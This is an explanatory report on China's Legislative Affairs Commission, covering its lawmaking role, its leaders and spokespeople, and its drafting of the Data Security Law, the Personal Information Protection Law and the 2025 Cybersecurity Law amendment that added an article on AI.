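# China's Legislative Affairs Commission and AI lawmaking: its leaders, its spokespeople and what they have said

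## What is the Legislative Affairs Commission, and what can it decide?

The Legislative Affairs Commission (法制工作委员会, or Fagongwei for short) is the professional legal staff of China's national legislature. Its employees draft bills, rewrite ministries' drafts, and compile the list of laws the legislature intends to take up. They have no vote, and the Commission cannot introduce a bill in its own name.

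China's legislature has two tiers. The National People's Congress (NPC), with nearly 3,000 delegates, meets once a year, usually in March, for about ten days. It alone can amend the constitution, and it passes the most important statutes. Its Standing Committee, with about 170 members, legislates during the rest of the year and passes the great majority of national laws. It meets roughly every two months for three to five days. Both bodies serve five-year terms. The present term runs to March 2028, according to the *FAQs* of NPC Observer, a specialist website on the Chinese legislature. The Standing Committee's chairman, vice-chairpersons and secretary-general form the sixteen-member Council of Chairpersons, which sets the agenda of each session and decides when a bill goes to a vote.

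Most Standing Committee members serve part-time, so staff do the detailed work on legal texts. The Standing Committee set up the Commission's forerunner in February 1979 to help rebuild the legal system after the Cultural Revolution. Peng Zhen, a senior Communist Party leader, headed it. The Party let the forerunner's 80 staff draft laws without asking for instructions, and they produced seven bills in three months, including the Criminal Law. In September 1983 the Standing Committee gave the body its present name. This history comes from Fan's (2018) profile, *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"*, which NPC Observer last updated in July 2025.

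There is no official count of the Commission's staff. A 2008 report gave a figure of about 170, and employees whom NPC Observer interviewed in 2014 and 2020 confirmed that there were more than 200. The Commission has eleven offices. Six each cover a field of law (criminal, civil, economic, state, administrative or social), and a seventh, added in 2018, covers the constitution. The other four handle legislative planning, the review of regulations, research and administration. No office has data or the internet in its title, so the names do not show which one handles bills on those subjects. As of July 2025, the director and two of the four deputy directors also held seats on the Standing Committee, and everyone else at the Commission was an unelected civil servant.

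### From the plan to the vote

A bill normally starts as an item in a legislative plan. The Standing Committee has adopted five-year plans since 1993 and annual ones since 2008, according to NPC Observer's archive. The Commission's staff gather proposals from Party and state bodies, provincial congresses, scholars and the public. Whoever proposes a law must at least argue that it is necessary and feasible. Staff can include or reject a proposal if the interested parties agree on it. If the parties disagree over an important bill, the Commission's internal guidelines call for further meetings with them first. Staff then rank the remaining proposals by urgency and readiness, but more senior bodies make the decision. The Party's central leadership must approve a five-year plan, and the Party Group that leads the Standing Committee must approve an annual one, before the Council of Chairpersons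 adopts either.

Drafting comes next, and it mostly happens in the government. The State Council (China's cabinet) is responsible, alone or with another body, for 89 of the 130 bills in the plan for 2023 to 2028, which NPC Observer (2023) translated in full. A ministry typically writes the text, and the Ministry of Justice reworks it before it leaves the cabinet. This can take years. Two drafts of a law to promote cultural industries went out for public comment in 2019, and the justice and culture ministries were still working on the text in October 2022, according to NPC Observer's (2023) analysis of the plan. The Commission's staff may join the drafting early, but the ministry leads it.

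The Council of Chairpersons is responsible for 13 of the 130 bills, and the Commission drafts almost everything that the Council submits. Some of these bills are fundamental statutes, such as the Civil Code of 2020. Others begin in a Party department, and the Commission turns the department's draft into a bill. Internet law can take this route too. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the Commission and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as the principal drafters of the 2025 amendment to that law. The Office is a Party body that is also the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

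Only those on a fixed list may formally submit a bill. *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (Wan, 2026) lists the Council of Chairpersons, the State Council, the Central Military Commission, the National Supervisory Commission, the supreme court, the supreme procuratorate, the NPC's special committees, and any group of more than ten Standing Committee members. The Legislative Affairs Commission is not on the list, so it depends on the Council of Chairpersons to submit bills. The Council of Chairpersons also chooses when a bill reaches the floor, so submitting one does not set a date for its consideration. On 18 August 2026, for instance, the Council called a session for 25 to 28 August and proposed an agenda with ten bills, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026).

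By default, the Standing Committee reviews a bill at three sessions. At the first, a senior official of the drafting body explains the text and members discuss it in small groups. The draft then usually goes online for public comment. This has been the practice for almost every first draft since April 2008 and for later, non-final drafts since 2013. The Commission's staff record the group discussions, consult ministries, local legislatures and experts, and summarize the public comments in an internal brief. The Constitution and Law Committee, a panel of NPC delegates, then revises the bill.

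Only that committee can put a revised text of a pending bill before the legislature. But it had just nineteen members in July 2025, eleven of them full-time by Fan's count, and it has no staff of its own. The Commission therefore proposes the amendments, and its office for the constitution gives an opinion on whether the draft is constitutional. The committee decides which amendments to adopt, taking the Party leadership's views into account, and presents the new version at the next session.

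Bills that went through three reviews between 2018 and 2023 took about ten months on average from first review to passage, according to NPC Observer's calculation from 51 cases. A minor amendment or an emergency measure can pass after one review. The Standing Committee considered the property law seven times before sending it to the full NPC. If a bill stalls for two years, the Council of Chairpersons may end its consideration.

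Shortly before the vote, Commission staff assess whether the law is workable, whether the timing is right and what effects to expect, and they tidy the language. To pass, the law needs the votes of a majority of all Standing Committee members, not just of those present. China's president then promulgates the law and cannot veto it. Only one bill in the Standing Committee's history, an amendment to the Highway Law, has failed to get a majority, and members have shelved four others indefinitely.

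### What a place in the annual plan is worth

The Council of Chairpersons approved the current plan in principle on 24 December 2025 and amended it on 20 April 2026. The legislature released it on 11 May, the same day as the State Council's separate plan, as Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), to give the plan its Chinese title, sorts bills into three groups:

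- Continued review (15 bills): the Standing Committee has already considered the bill at least once and expects to take it further.
- First review (19 bills): the Standing Committee expects to receive and consider the bill for the first time during the year.
- Preparatory projects (22 named laws, plus a few broad subjects, artificial intelligence among them): the responsible bodies are to press on with research and drafting, and review will follow "as circumstances warrant" (视情安排审议).

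Preparatory projects "most likely won't be submitted for review" in the year in question, according to Changhao Wei (2025) in *March 2025*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter. Tracing each bill in the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) to its place a year later shows more clearly how far that holds and how firm the other two groups are.

| Group in the 2025 plan | Bills named | Not in the 2026 plan | Continued review in 2026 | First review in 2026 | Preparatory in 2026 |
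|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued review | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First review | 23 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Preparatory | 22 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The twenty bills that left the top two groups almost certainly became law. They match, in number and kind, the six new and fourteen revised laws that the legislature adopted in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). A bill under continued review is therefore very likely, but not certain, to pass. The Financial Stability Law had been through two reviews, the 2025 plan scheduled it for August, and Wei expected it to pass that year, but it was still pending in the 2026 plan.

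A listing for first review is a less reliable sign that a bill will be reviewed that year. Five of the 23 bills were delayed by a full year, including the Finance Law and the revision of the central bank law, and the revision of the State Compensation Law returned to the preparatory list. Wei's rule of thumb for preparatory projects held in most cases. Ten of the 22 stayed on the preparatory list, including the telecommunications law, but four, including the trademark revision, had their first review before the 2026 plan was drawn up.

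A bill also does not have to be on the preparatory list before its first review. The revision of the Criminal Procedure Law had no entry in the 2025 plan and went straight to first review in 2026. Each plan also has a clause that lets the Standing Committee take up unlisted bills to carry out Party decisions. The subjects of the August 2026 session included the legal profession and defence mobilisation, although the revision of the Lawyers Law was only a preparatory project and defence mobilisation had no entry of its own in that year's plan.

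The five-year plan is equally loose and has three categories of its own. Category I contains bills developed enough to submit within the term, Category II contains bills to be submitted when conditions allow, and Category III contains subjects that need further study. NPC Observer found that the two previous legislatures reviewed about 75 per cent of Category I and 25 per cent of Category II. Zhao Leji, the Standing Committee's chairman, has called the current plan "aspirational and guiding in nature".

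### How much influence the Commission has

On paper, the Commission is a service department. The late Cai Dingjian, a leading scholar of the NPC, classed it as a "working body", which may exercise certain statutory powers but cannot issue enforceable orders in its own name and exists to serve the bodies that can. Provincial legislatures and central agencies ask the Commission how laws apply, but scholars agree that its answers are not binding. In 2003 it advised that a court in Hunan could not demand a person's telephone records, because the constitution protects private correspondence. Chinese courts have continued to obtain such records without legal consequence.

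Under the 2026 plan, the Standing Committee must refer major questions in legislation to the Party's central leadership. NPC Observer doubts that the Standing Committee still pushes back against the leadership as it did before Xi Jinping took office in 2012. If legislators who can vote do not push back, their staff are unlikely to.

Other scholars look at who does the work and reach a different conclusion. In 2013, Lu Qunxing called the staff "invisible legislators". The Standing Committee meets only every two months, so floor time is scarce, and Lu described those who ration it as the "allocator and guardian of legislative resources". A former deputy director of the Commission described the work less grandly, telling Fan and the profile's other contributors that planning meant repeatedly balancing interests and that some players, such as the banks, had more influence than others.

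The Commission's control over the text of bills may matter more than its control over the plan. Legislators and the Constitution and Law Committee receive the Commission's summary of public comments, not the comments themselves. Chu Chenge, another Chinese legal scholar, argued in 2017 that staff can use this position to "filter out views with which [Standing Committee] leadership disagrees". Cai similarly complained in 2004 that because members speak only within their own small groups, staff can pick and choose among their opinions. The American scholar Michael Dowdle wrote in 1997 that lobbyists were increasingly targeting the Commission. According to Fan's profile, this is because those who lost out at earlier stages hope to sway its staff while the bill is under revision.

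The Commission also has something close to a final say in one field, which is checking regulations, local legislation and judicial interpretations against the constitution and national law. If the body that issued a rule refuses to change it, the Commission can only ask the Standing Committee to annul it. That has never happened, and the issuing bodies have generally complied, sometimes after a delay.

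It is harder to prove that the Commission has hidden power over bills. It has published few of its internal briefs, so outsiders cannot compare what people submitted with what legislators read. Much of the scholarship is also old, and Dowdle and Cai were describing a legislature that the Party supervised less closely. The filtering that Chu describes would serve the Standing Committee's leaders at least as much as the staff. The Commission probably has real discretion over wording and the order of business when the leadership has not settled on an outcome, but very little once the leadership has decided.

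A dispute in 2023 shows how hard it is to tell whether the Commission's staff proposed a change or carried out an instruction from above. A draft revision of the law on minor public-order offences would have punished clothing or speech that hurt "the feelings of the Chinese people". People submitted almost 126,000 comments within a month. The Commission publicly welcomed the comments and promised to study them and suggest improvements. Later drafts left the wording out, but whether the staff proposed the deletion or were told to make it is not public.

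## Who leads the Commission, and who speaks for it?

Shen Chunyao became director of the Commission on 27 April 2017, succeeding Li Shishi, and was probably still director in early December 2026. Huang Haihua was the spokesperson at its press conference on 30 October 2026. Several other senior posts have changed hands in recent years, so a statement of who holds a post is reliable only if it is dated.

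### Shen Chunyao, the director

Shen, a native of Shandong province born in May 1960, studied at Jilin University and the China University of Political Science and Law. After working for the State Council, he spent fourteen years in the legislature before taking over the Commission. He joined the NPC's finance committee in March 2003 and its law committee in October 2004, and first worked at the Commission as a deputy director, from April 2007 to December 2008. He then ran the research office of the Standing Committee's General Office, its administrative arm, and became a deputy secretary-general of the Standing Committee in April 2011.

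Shen, who also sits on the Standing Committee, is a vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee, according to Fan's profile. He therefore helps decide which of his own staff's amendments go into a bill. Two of his deputies also had this role in July 2025.

Since March 2018 Shen has also chaired the committees that advise the Standing Committee on the Basic Laws of Hong Kong and Macao, the two cities' constitutional documents. He had just helped draft that month's amendments to the national constitution, which abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong's new top Basic Law official* suggested that his appointment could mean closer scrutiny of whether Hong Kong's laws fit the national constitution.

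The Commission's constitutional work has also grown under Shen. Officials say they have checked every bill against the constitution since March 2018, and by July 2025 the Commission had released twelve of its opinions on constitutional questions. One, from 2021, defended a bill to let couples have three children. The constitution requires the state to promote "family planning", which meant the one-child policy when the text was adopted in 1982, but the Commission argued that the phrase was flexible enough to cover a policy of encouraging births. Huang Mingtao, a Chinese law professor, found that these reviews have helped bills more often than they have obstructed them. The checks grew out of a wider reorganisation of state bodies in 2018, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to Shen.

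Public remarks by Shen on AI, data or other emerging technology are hard to find. On 12 September 2025 he told a press conference that the legislature had passed 36 new laws and made 63 revisions to existing ones since 2021, and he named the Personal Information Protection Law among the most important. Xinhua's report on the event, *China formulates 36 new laws since 2021* (2025), includes no remark by him on AI. Almost nothing can be inferred from his mention of the Personal Information Protection Law in a list of achievements about what he thinks a future technology law should contain.

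That press conference is also the latest firm date for Shen in the post. The evidence from 2026 is indirect: senior appointees swear an oath to the constitution after the session that appoints them, and no new director did so at three of that year's ceremonies. Yang Heqing took the oath as a deputy director of the Commission on 26 February, according to the National People's Congress' *Official pledges allegiance to Constitution* (2026). Zeng Ping did so on 26 June, according to the National People's Congress' *Officials pledge allegiance to Constitution* (2026). On 6 November, all twelve oath-takers were joining NPC special committees, according to Xinhua's *全国人大常委会举行宪法宣誓仪式* (2026). The Standing Committee held other sessions during the year, so these ceremonies make a change of director unlikely but do not rule it out.

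### The deputy directors

Yang and Zeng joined at least one other deputy director, Huang Wei. On 27 May 2026 Huang represented the Commission at a government press conference on the rule of law and reported progress on the five-year legislative plan. The Standing Committee had completed 58 of the 79 bills in Category I, the most advanced group, according to GMT8 Press' *The 2026 legislative work plan* (2026). That is 73.4 per cent, close to the share that the two previous legislatures reviewed in their full terms, and the current legislature had almost two years left.

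Wu Zeng, whom older lists name as a deputy director of the Commission, spoke at the same press conference in his role as a vice-minister of justice. *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (Ji, 2026) reports his account of the State Council's legislative plans, which included work on AI. By 27 May 2026, Wu had therefore moved from the legislature's staff to the Ministry of Justice, which revises bills before the State Council submits them. The exact date of the move is unclear.

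It is also unclear who else was a deputy director in late 2026. Zhang Yong, who appears in older lists, stopped being a vice-chairman of the Hong Kong Basic Law Committee on 12 September 2025 and Lei Jianbin replaced him, according to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Members of the Sixth Committee for the Basic Law*. Zhang may have left the Commission as well, but that list gives no Commission post for either official. Wang Ruihe and Sun Zhenping also appear in older lists, but nothing from 2026 confirms that they remain.

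### How the spokesperson system works

The Commission had no regular spokesperson until 2019. In the middle of that year, with the approval of the Party's Central Propaganda Department, it set up a spokespersons' office inside its Research Office. The Commission held its first press conference on 21 August and named two spokespersons: Zang Tiewei, head of the Research Office, and Yue Zhongming, head of the Legislative Planning Office. Zang said the system would help people understand how China makes laws, and gave out a telephone number for questions from the public (Cao, 2019, *Legislative Affairs Commission spokespersons appointed*).

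Zang spent about the first hour on public comments on recent bills. The Legislation Law had required the legislature to report to the public on these consultations since 2015, but this was the first time it had done so, according to NPC Observer's *At First Press Conference, NPCSC Legislative Commission Reports on Public Comments*. The website welcomed the step but criticised how little Zang disclosed. He summarised the comments only orally and in very general terms, then said that the drafters had taken the views into account, were still studying them, or had rejected them for various reasons. NPC Observer wanted written summaries showing which comments the legislature had and had not accepted, and why. The legislature had published long written summaries when it first consulted the public on selected bills in the 2000s.

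Journalists could still ask about sensitive subjects that day. Replying to Reuters, Zang effectively ruled out same-sex marriage in the near future, although campaigners had flooded the legislature's comment system with messages in favour of it. The Civil Code passed the next year without it. When a *Legal Daily* reporter asked about progress on a property tax law, Zang ignored the question. He did answer on personal information protection, saying the law was on the agenda and was taking time to draft, but gave no date. The law passed two years later, in August 2021.

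The Commission now generally holds a press conference a few days before each regular session of the Standing Committee. On 21 August 2026, four days before a session opened, Huang Haihua went through eight pending bills and described the main changes in each new draft. The new draft of the defence mobilisation law, for example, added a clause on the use of advanced technology. Huang also promoted a bilingual edition of the new Environmental Code and then took questions, according to People's Daily's *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026).

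NPC Observer's criticism still largely applied when it updated Fan's profile in July 2025. The spokespersons typically say how many people commented on a bill and how many comments they made, but the profile calls their summaries "terse—if not perfunctory". The spokespersons have improved in one respect since December 2022, by naming citizens, NPC delegates and local outreach offices whose suggestions were useful. This shows that some comments reach the drafters, but not which ones the Commission rejected.

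Press access has narrowed. Most questions now appear to be arranged in advance, and no overseas outlet has asked one since October 2019. According to the profile, it is unclear whether foreign reporters are still allowed in. The public now learns what is in a new draft several days earlier than before, but the briefings have mostly replaced the press conferences that the Standing Committee's General Office used to hold after each session, where officials discussed new laws in depth and disclosed the vote counts.

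### From Zang Tiewei to Huang Haihua

Zang was still the spokesperson on 14 April 2022, when he previewed that year's legislative plan, according to China Daily's *NPC Standing Committee to release 2022 legislative agenda* (2022). A photograph caption in the July 2025 version of Fan's profile calls Zang the "then head" of the Research Office, which suggests he had left that job by then. It is uncertain exactly when he left, or what he and Yue did next.

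Wang Xiang briefed the press for the Commission in October 2025. China Daily's *Deputies now more engaged in legislation* (2025) reported that Huang Haihua did so on 19 December 2025 and said that 19 legislative projects had drawn on 43 motions from NPC delegates. Huang was also the spokesperson in August 2026 and on 30 October 2026, according to Yicai's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行* (2026).

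Huang may not have replaced Wang as spokesperson. As of July 2025, the heads of the Research Office and the Legislative Planning Office shared the role, as Zang and Yue had in 2019. If they still do, a change of speaker between press conferences may mean only that the two are taking turns.

Two officials outside the Commission have similar titles. Lou Qinjian was the spokesman for the full NPC's annual session in March 2026, according to China Daily's *Legislation advances socialist market economy and whole-process people's democracy* (2026). Song Rui, a deputy secretary-general of the Standing Committee, appeared as its news spokesperson on 9 September 2026, according to China.com.cn's *中国发布丨全国人大常委会* (2026). English-language news reports often shorten all these titles to "a spokesperson for China's top legislature", so checking the name helps avoid wrongly attributing a remark to the Commission.

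### How much weight each kind of statement carries

The weight of a statement about future legislation depends mainly on who approved it.

- **Work report.** The Standing Committee's chairman delivers it to the full NPC each March, and the delegates vote on it. They approved Zhao Leji's most recent one on 12 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *China releases full text of NPC Standing Committee work report* (2026). It reviews the past year and sets priorities for the next. The full NPC has never voted down anything on its agenda, so the vote makes the report formal but does not test it.
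- **Annual legislative plan.** The Council of Chairpersons approves it, and NPC Observer classes it as an internal work document. Despite its loose record, it is usually a better guide to timing than the work report, because it sorts individual bills by how far they should get that year.
- **Spokesperson's statement.** It comes from a staff body that cannot commit the legislature. It is most reliable when it passes on a decision that someone else has already made. Zang's preview in April 2022 came three days after the Council of Chairpersons had settled the plan, and on 30 October 2026 Huang was announcing session dates that the Council had chosen.
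- **Article by a member of staff.** It can explain what the drafters meant or what they would like to see, but it decides nothing.

The Standing Committee does not always act on a spokesperson's warning, even one that sounds like a decision. In November 2019 a Hong Kong court struck down part of a law that the city's government had used to ban masks at protests. One of the Commission's spokespersons said the judges had intruded on the Standing Committee's exclusive power to interpret the Basic Law, and threatened that the Standing Committee would intervene. It never did, probably because an appeal court upheld the law.

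People can also invoke the Commission's statements years later. In spring 2020 a spokesperson said in an interview that local governments fighting COVID-19 must not "exceed the necessary limits" when they restricted people's rights. Two years later, Shanghai residents circulated the interview online to protest against being shut in their homes. The spokesperson's reading of the law was official but did not bind the city.

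Articles by staff occasionally gain standing after publication. The Foreign Investment Law of 2019 covers more kinds of foreign investors than the constitution mentions. After it passed, the Commission's Office for Constitution published an article arguing that the wider wording was consistent with the constitution's spirit. Officials later described the article as an "interpretive research opinion", the first such document available to the public. Unlike an article in which one employee argues for a law that does not yet exist, this one had the advantages of a whole office's backing and a law that had already passed.

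## What did the Commission do on data protection, data security and the 2025 AI clause?

The Commission drafted the Data Security Law of 2021 on its own. It worked with the Cyberspace Administration of China to draft the Personal Information Protection Law, passed the same year, and the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. All three cover artificial intelligence. The 2021 laws impose duties on companies that handle data, with or without AI, and set fines for most breaches, while the AI article that legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 gives tasks only to the state.

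### The Data Security Law

NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the Commission as the only principal drafter. Liu Junchen, then a deputy director of the Commission, presented the bill to the Standing Committee on 28 June 2020 on behalf of the Council of Chairpersons. In his explanation, published with the law in the Standing Committee's gazette, Liu argued that there could be no national security without data security. He also cited the Party's policy of integrating the internet, big data and AI with the rest of the economy.

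The public could comment on the first draft until 16 August 2020, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *China Issues Draft Data Security Law* (2020). The Standing Committee considered the bill a second time in late April 2021 and a third time on 7 June. It passed the law on 10 June, and the law took effect on 1 September.

The second draft kept the structure of the first but adjusted the data classification system and added penalties, as the US International Trade Administration noted in *China Laws on Data Security and Personal Information Protection* (2021). Some of the most important changes came only in the final text. It added a category of "national core data" and a coordination mechanism under the Party's central national security body, according to Duan, Cai and Hu (2021) in *开启数据安全治理新篇章*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun. It also raised the maximum fine for giving data to foreign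 courts or police without approval to 5 million yuan.

The law applies to AI, though none of its articles mentions AI by name, because it defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, and processing as everything from collection to publication. Gathering text to train a language model and running patient records through a diagnostic system therefore both count as data processing.

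Article 21 sorts data by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm that a leak, alteration or misuse would cause. Ministries and local governments must draw up catalogues of "important data". Core data, which concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests, is subject to stricter controls.

Data with a higher classification carries more duties. Under Articles 27 and 29, everyone who processes data must manage its security throughout processing, watch for risks, fix flaws and report incidents. Those who process important data must also name a person and a department responsible for its security. Article 30 requires them to assess their risks regularly and send the results to the authorities. If a ministry had listed a set of hospital records as important data, a company training a model on them would have to do all of this.

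Breaking these rules can bring a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million yuan if the consequences are serious. The maximum is 10 million yuan when a violation of the core data rules harms national interests.

Article 28 is the closest the law comes to an AI ethics rule. It requires research into new data technologies to serve human welfare and conform to social morality and ethics. The article on fines covers breaches of Articles 27, 29 and 30, but not Article 28.

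### The Personal Information Protection Law

The Commission and the Cyberspace Administration's parent office began work on this bill in 2018, and Liu presented it on 13 October 2020. In his explanation, also in the gazette, he counted 39 motions and suggestions from NPC delegates on the subject during that legislature's term. He said the drafters had studied foreign laws and commissioned research from a panel of experts. The Commission's economic law office seems to have handled the bill. Its head, Wang Ruihe, said in early 2021 that the office planned to consult more widely and improve the draft, China Daily reported.

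NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* dates the second review to 26 April 2021. This is more plausible than the gazette's date of 16 April, because the report presented at the review mentions a committee meeting on 20 April. The third review began on 17 August, the Standing Committee passed the law on 20 August, and it took effect on 1 November.

The reports between readings give the reason for each main change and are more informative than the spokespersons' short summaries of public comments. After the first review, the Constitution and Law Committee added a way for people to refuse personalised marketing and placed extra duties on the largest platforms. It also shifted the burden of proof, so that a company whose data processing harms someone must pay damages unless it proves it was not at fault. Some ministries and experts wanted the Cyberspace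 Administration to have a stronger coordinating role, so the committee added a clause requiring the administration to organise special rules for facial recognition, AI and other new technologies. That clause became part of Article 62, so a national statute already mentioned AI by name in 2021.

The third draft classed the data of children under 14 as sensitive and let people move their data to another company. Changes continued into the last two days, when the committee agreed to the China Consumers Association's request to give consumer groups an explicit right to sue over mass violations.

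Two articles of the finished law matter most for AI. Article 24 covers automated decision-making, which the law defines as using a computer program to analyse or assess a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit, and then to make a decision. It has four main rules:

- The decision process must be transparent and its results fair.
- Companies may not use it to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms of trade.
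- Anyone who sends personalised content or advertising must also offer a version that is not based on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse.
- If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and can refuse a decision made by automated means alone.

Article 55 also requires companies to assess the impact on personal information before using such a system, and they must keep the assessment for at least three years.

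Article 26 governs cameras and identification equipment in public places, including facial recognition. Operators may install the equipment only where public security requires it, and they must put up clear signs. They may not use the images for anything else unless the person gives separate consent.

The issue had already reached the courts. In October 2019 a wildlife park in Hangzhou told Guo Bing, an annual pass holder, that visitors who did not register their faces could no longer enter normally. Guo had signed up when the park used fingerprints, and he sued it for breach of contract, according to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. Under the new law, a customer in that position could rely on more than a contract, because biometric data counts as sensitive and normally requires separate consent. Article 26 still leaves the authorities wide room, because they can justify many cameras on grounds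 of "public security".

For serious violations of the law, including serious breaches of either article, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its previous year's turnover.

### How a complaint about prices became law

The origins of the ban on unreasonable price differences are unusually well documented. Chinese consumers had long complained of *dashuju shashu* (大数据杀熟), roughly "using big data to fleece regular customers". Global Times' *Personal information protection law under third reading* (2021) described how some had paid for membership of a travel or food delivery service and then found that new customers paid less for the same thing.

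Liu's October 2020 explanation mentioned automated decision-making but not prices. The changes reported at the second review, in April 2021, covered marketing but not prices. Standing Committee members, local authorities, ministries and members of the public then asked for rules that explicitly targeted the practice. The Constitution and Law Committee reviewed the draft on 14 and 28 July, with an official from the Cyberspace Administration's parent office present, and proposed a new sentence against unreasonable price differences.

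Also on 28 July, the Commission held its usual pre-vote assessment with delegates, scholars, local officials and companies. Participants generally judged the draft workable and recommended passing it soon.

Zang Tiewei, the Commission's spokesperson, told the press about the change on 13 August, after the committee had already revised the draft. He said people were worried about user profiling and recommendation algorithms, and had complained widely about unwanted messages and the use of big data against consumers. In response, the draft included specific rules on automated decisions. The South China Morning Post's *New draft of China's personal information protection law adds restrictions* reported that companies would have to ensure the results were "fair" and "just".

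The sentence went before the Standing Committee on 17 August and became part of Article 24 three days later, unchanged. It does not define "unreasonable", so regulators and courts have to decide whether, for example, a discount for new customers is lawful.

Public anger clearly influenced the law, but it was not the only pressure. Shenzhen had already adopted a local regulation against the same practice, which allowed fines of up to 50 million yuan from January 2022. It is unclear whether the Commission's staff, the Cyberspace Administration or a legislator wrote the sentence.

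### The path of the Cybersecurity Law amendment

The Commission was the sole principal drafter of the original Cybersecurity Law, which the Standing Committee passed in November 2016 by 154 votes to none, with one abstention. The law took effect on 1 June 2017. The Cyberspace Administration published the first drafts of its amendments. It consulted the public from 12 to 29 September 2022 and again from 28 March to 27 April 2025, according to NPC Observer. Mayer Brown's *China Proposes Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law* (2025) explained that the 2025 draft was meant to raise penalties and bring them into line with the two laws of 2021.

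The Standing Committee first reviewed the amendment on 8 September 2025. The bill, which concerned liability and fines, closely followed the regulator's March draft, according to MLex's *China's top legislature issues draft cybersecurity law amendment for public comment* (2025). Xinhua's *China mulls amendment to cybersecurity law to strengthen legal responsibilities* (2025) did not mention AI. Public consultation ran from 12 September to 11 October and drew 162 comments from 108 individuals and organisations, far fewer than the public-order bill drew in 2023.

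At the next stage, on 23 October, Wang Xiang, speaking for the Commission, announced that the new draft would include an article on AI safety and development. Wang called it a "provision of principle" (原则性规定), according to Huanqiu's *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). He described the amendment as a "small incision", meaning that it changed only selected parts of the law.

Wang gave economic and security reasons for the article, saying AI was a strategic technology that could give China's modernisation momentum but also brought new risks, according to China Policy's *Rationale behind Cybersecurity Law revision*. He also cited Xi Jinping's instructions to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) put the number of generative AI users in China at 515 million in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier.

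The second review began on 24 October, and the Standing Committee passed the amendment on 28 October. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Wang made his announcement five days before the vote, after the public consultation had closed, so the public had no formal opportunity to comment on the wording of the AI article.

### What Article 20 requires

The new Article 20 has two short paragraphs. Jin (2026), in *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, quoted the first in full and summarised the second. In substance they commit the state to the following:

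- **Research and algorithms.** The state supports basic research in AI theory and the development of key technologies such as algorithms. The article sets no budget and creates no programme.
- **Data and computing power.** The state promotes infrastructure, including training data resources and computing power. Developers get no right to use anyone's data, and the consent rules of the Personal Information Protection Law still apply.
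- **Ethics.** The state improves ethical rules for AI. The article contains no such rules itself.
- **Risk and supervision.** The state strengthens risk monitoring, risk assessment and security supervision. The article does not require companies to test their models or report accidents.
- **Use of AI.** The state promotes the application and healthy development of AI, and supports using it to improve cybersecurity.

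Wang's summary on 23 October differed slightly from the final text. He spoke of "AI infrastructure" in general, while the article names training data and computing power. He also said the state would "innovate" in AI supervision as well as strengthen it. The final text also promotes the "application" of AI, a word he did not use. Legislators may have changed the draft during the session, or Wang may have been paraphrasing.

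The state is the subject of every clause in the article, so the article binds public authorities, but only loosely, since it names no agency and sets no deadline. It places no duties on companies, so they face no penalty under it. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) likewise finds no detailed compliance obligations in it, but treats it as a legal basis for later AI regulations. Article 62 of the Personal Information Protection Law is narrower but more concrete, because it requires a particular regulator to have rules written.

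The rest of the amendment does affect companies. For example, it raises fines and adds a penalty for selling critical network equipment without security certification. An AI company that runs an online service has the same general security duties under the law as any other network operator. Summaries of the amendment are therefore easy to misread. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) told clients to expect "multiple new and enhanced compliance requirements" and also mentioned "dedicated provisions on artificial intelligence governance". Both phrases are defensible, but a reader could conclude that the new requirements come from the AI provisions.

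Article 20 does not require AI-generated content to be labelled. That duty comes from separate measures that took effect on 1 September 2025, a week before the Standing Committee first discussed the amendment. Under those measures, providers must attach visible labels to AI-generated content and put hidden identifiers in the file's metadata, and platforms must check for those identifiers. Likewise, the requirement for organisations to set up AI ethics committees comes from trial measures in force since March 2026, not from Article 20.

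### The Commission's part in each law

| | Data Security Law | Personal Information Protection Law | 2025 Cybersecurity Law amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal drafters | The Commission | The Commission and the Cyberspace Administration's parent office | The same two bodies |
| First review to passage | Just under 12 months, three reviews | 10 months, three reviews | 7 weeks, two reviews |
| Important late addition | National core data | Ban on unreasonable price differences | Article 20 on AI |
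| Names AI in its articles | No | Yes, in Article 62 | Yes, in Article 20 |
| Fines for companies under the provisions that reach AI | Yes, except for the ethics article | Yes | None under Article 20 |

The Council of Chairpersons formally submitted all three bills, and the Commission's staff organised the consultations and explained the changes to the press. The three processes differed mainly in how much of the text existed before the bill reached the legislature. For the amendment, the Cyberspace Administration had already released two drafts for public comment, and the bill as first submitted was nearly the same as the second draft.

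The Commission was the sole drafter, but the ministries still constrained it. DigiChina's *China's Draft Privacy Law Adds Platform Self-Governance, Solidifies CAC's Role* described a continuing contest in which the Cyberspace Administration led on personal information and the Ministry of Public Security led on data security more broadly. The Data Security Law gives powers to both agencies and to the ministries in charge of each industry, and places a national security body above them all. This division of powers looks more like a settlement between agencies than a design by the Commission's lawyers, although the official explanation does not describe it that way.

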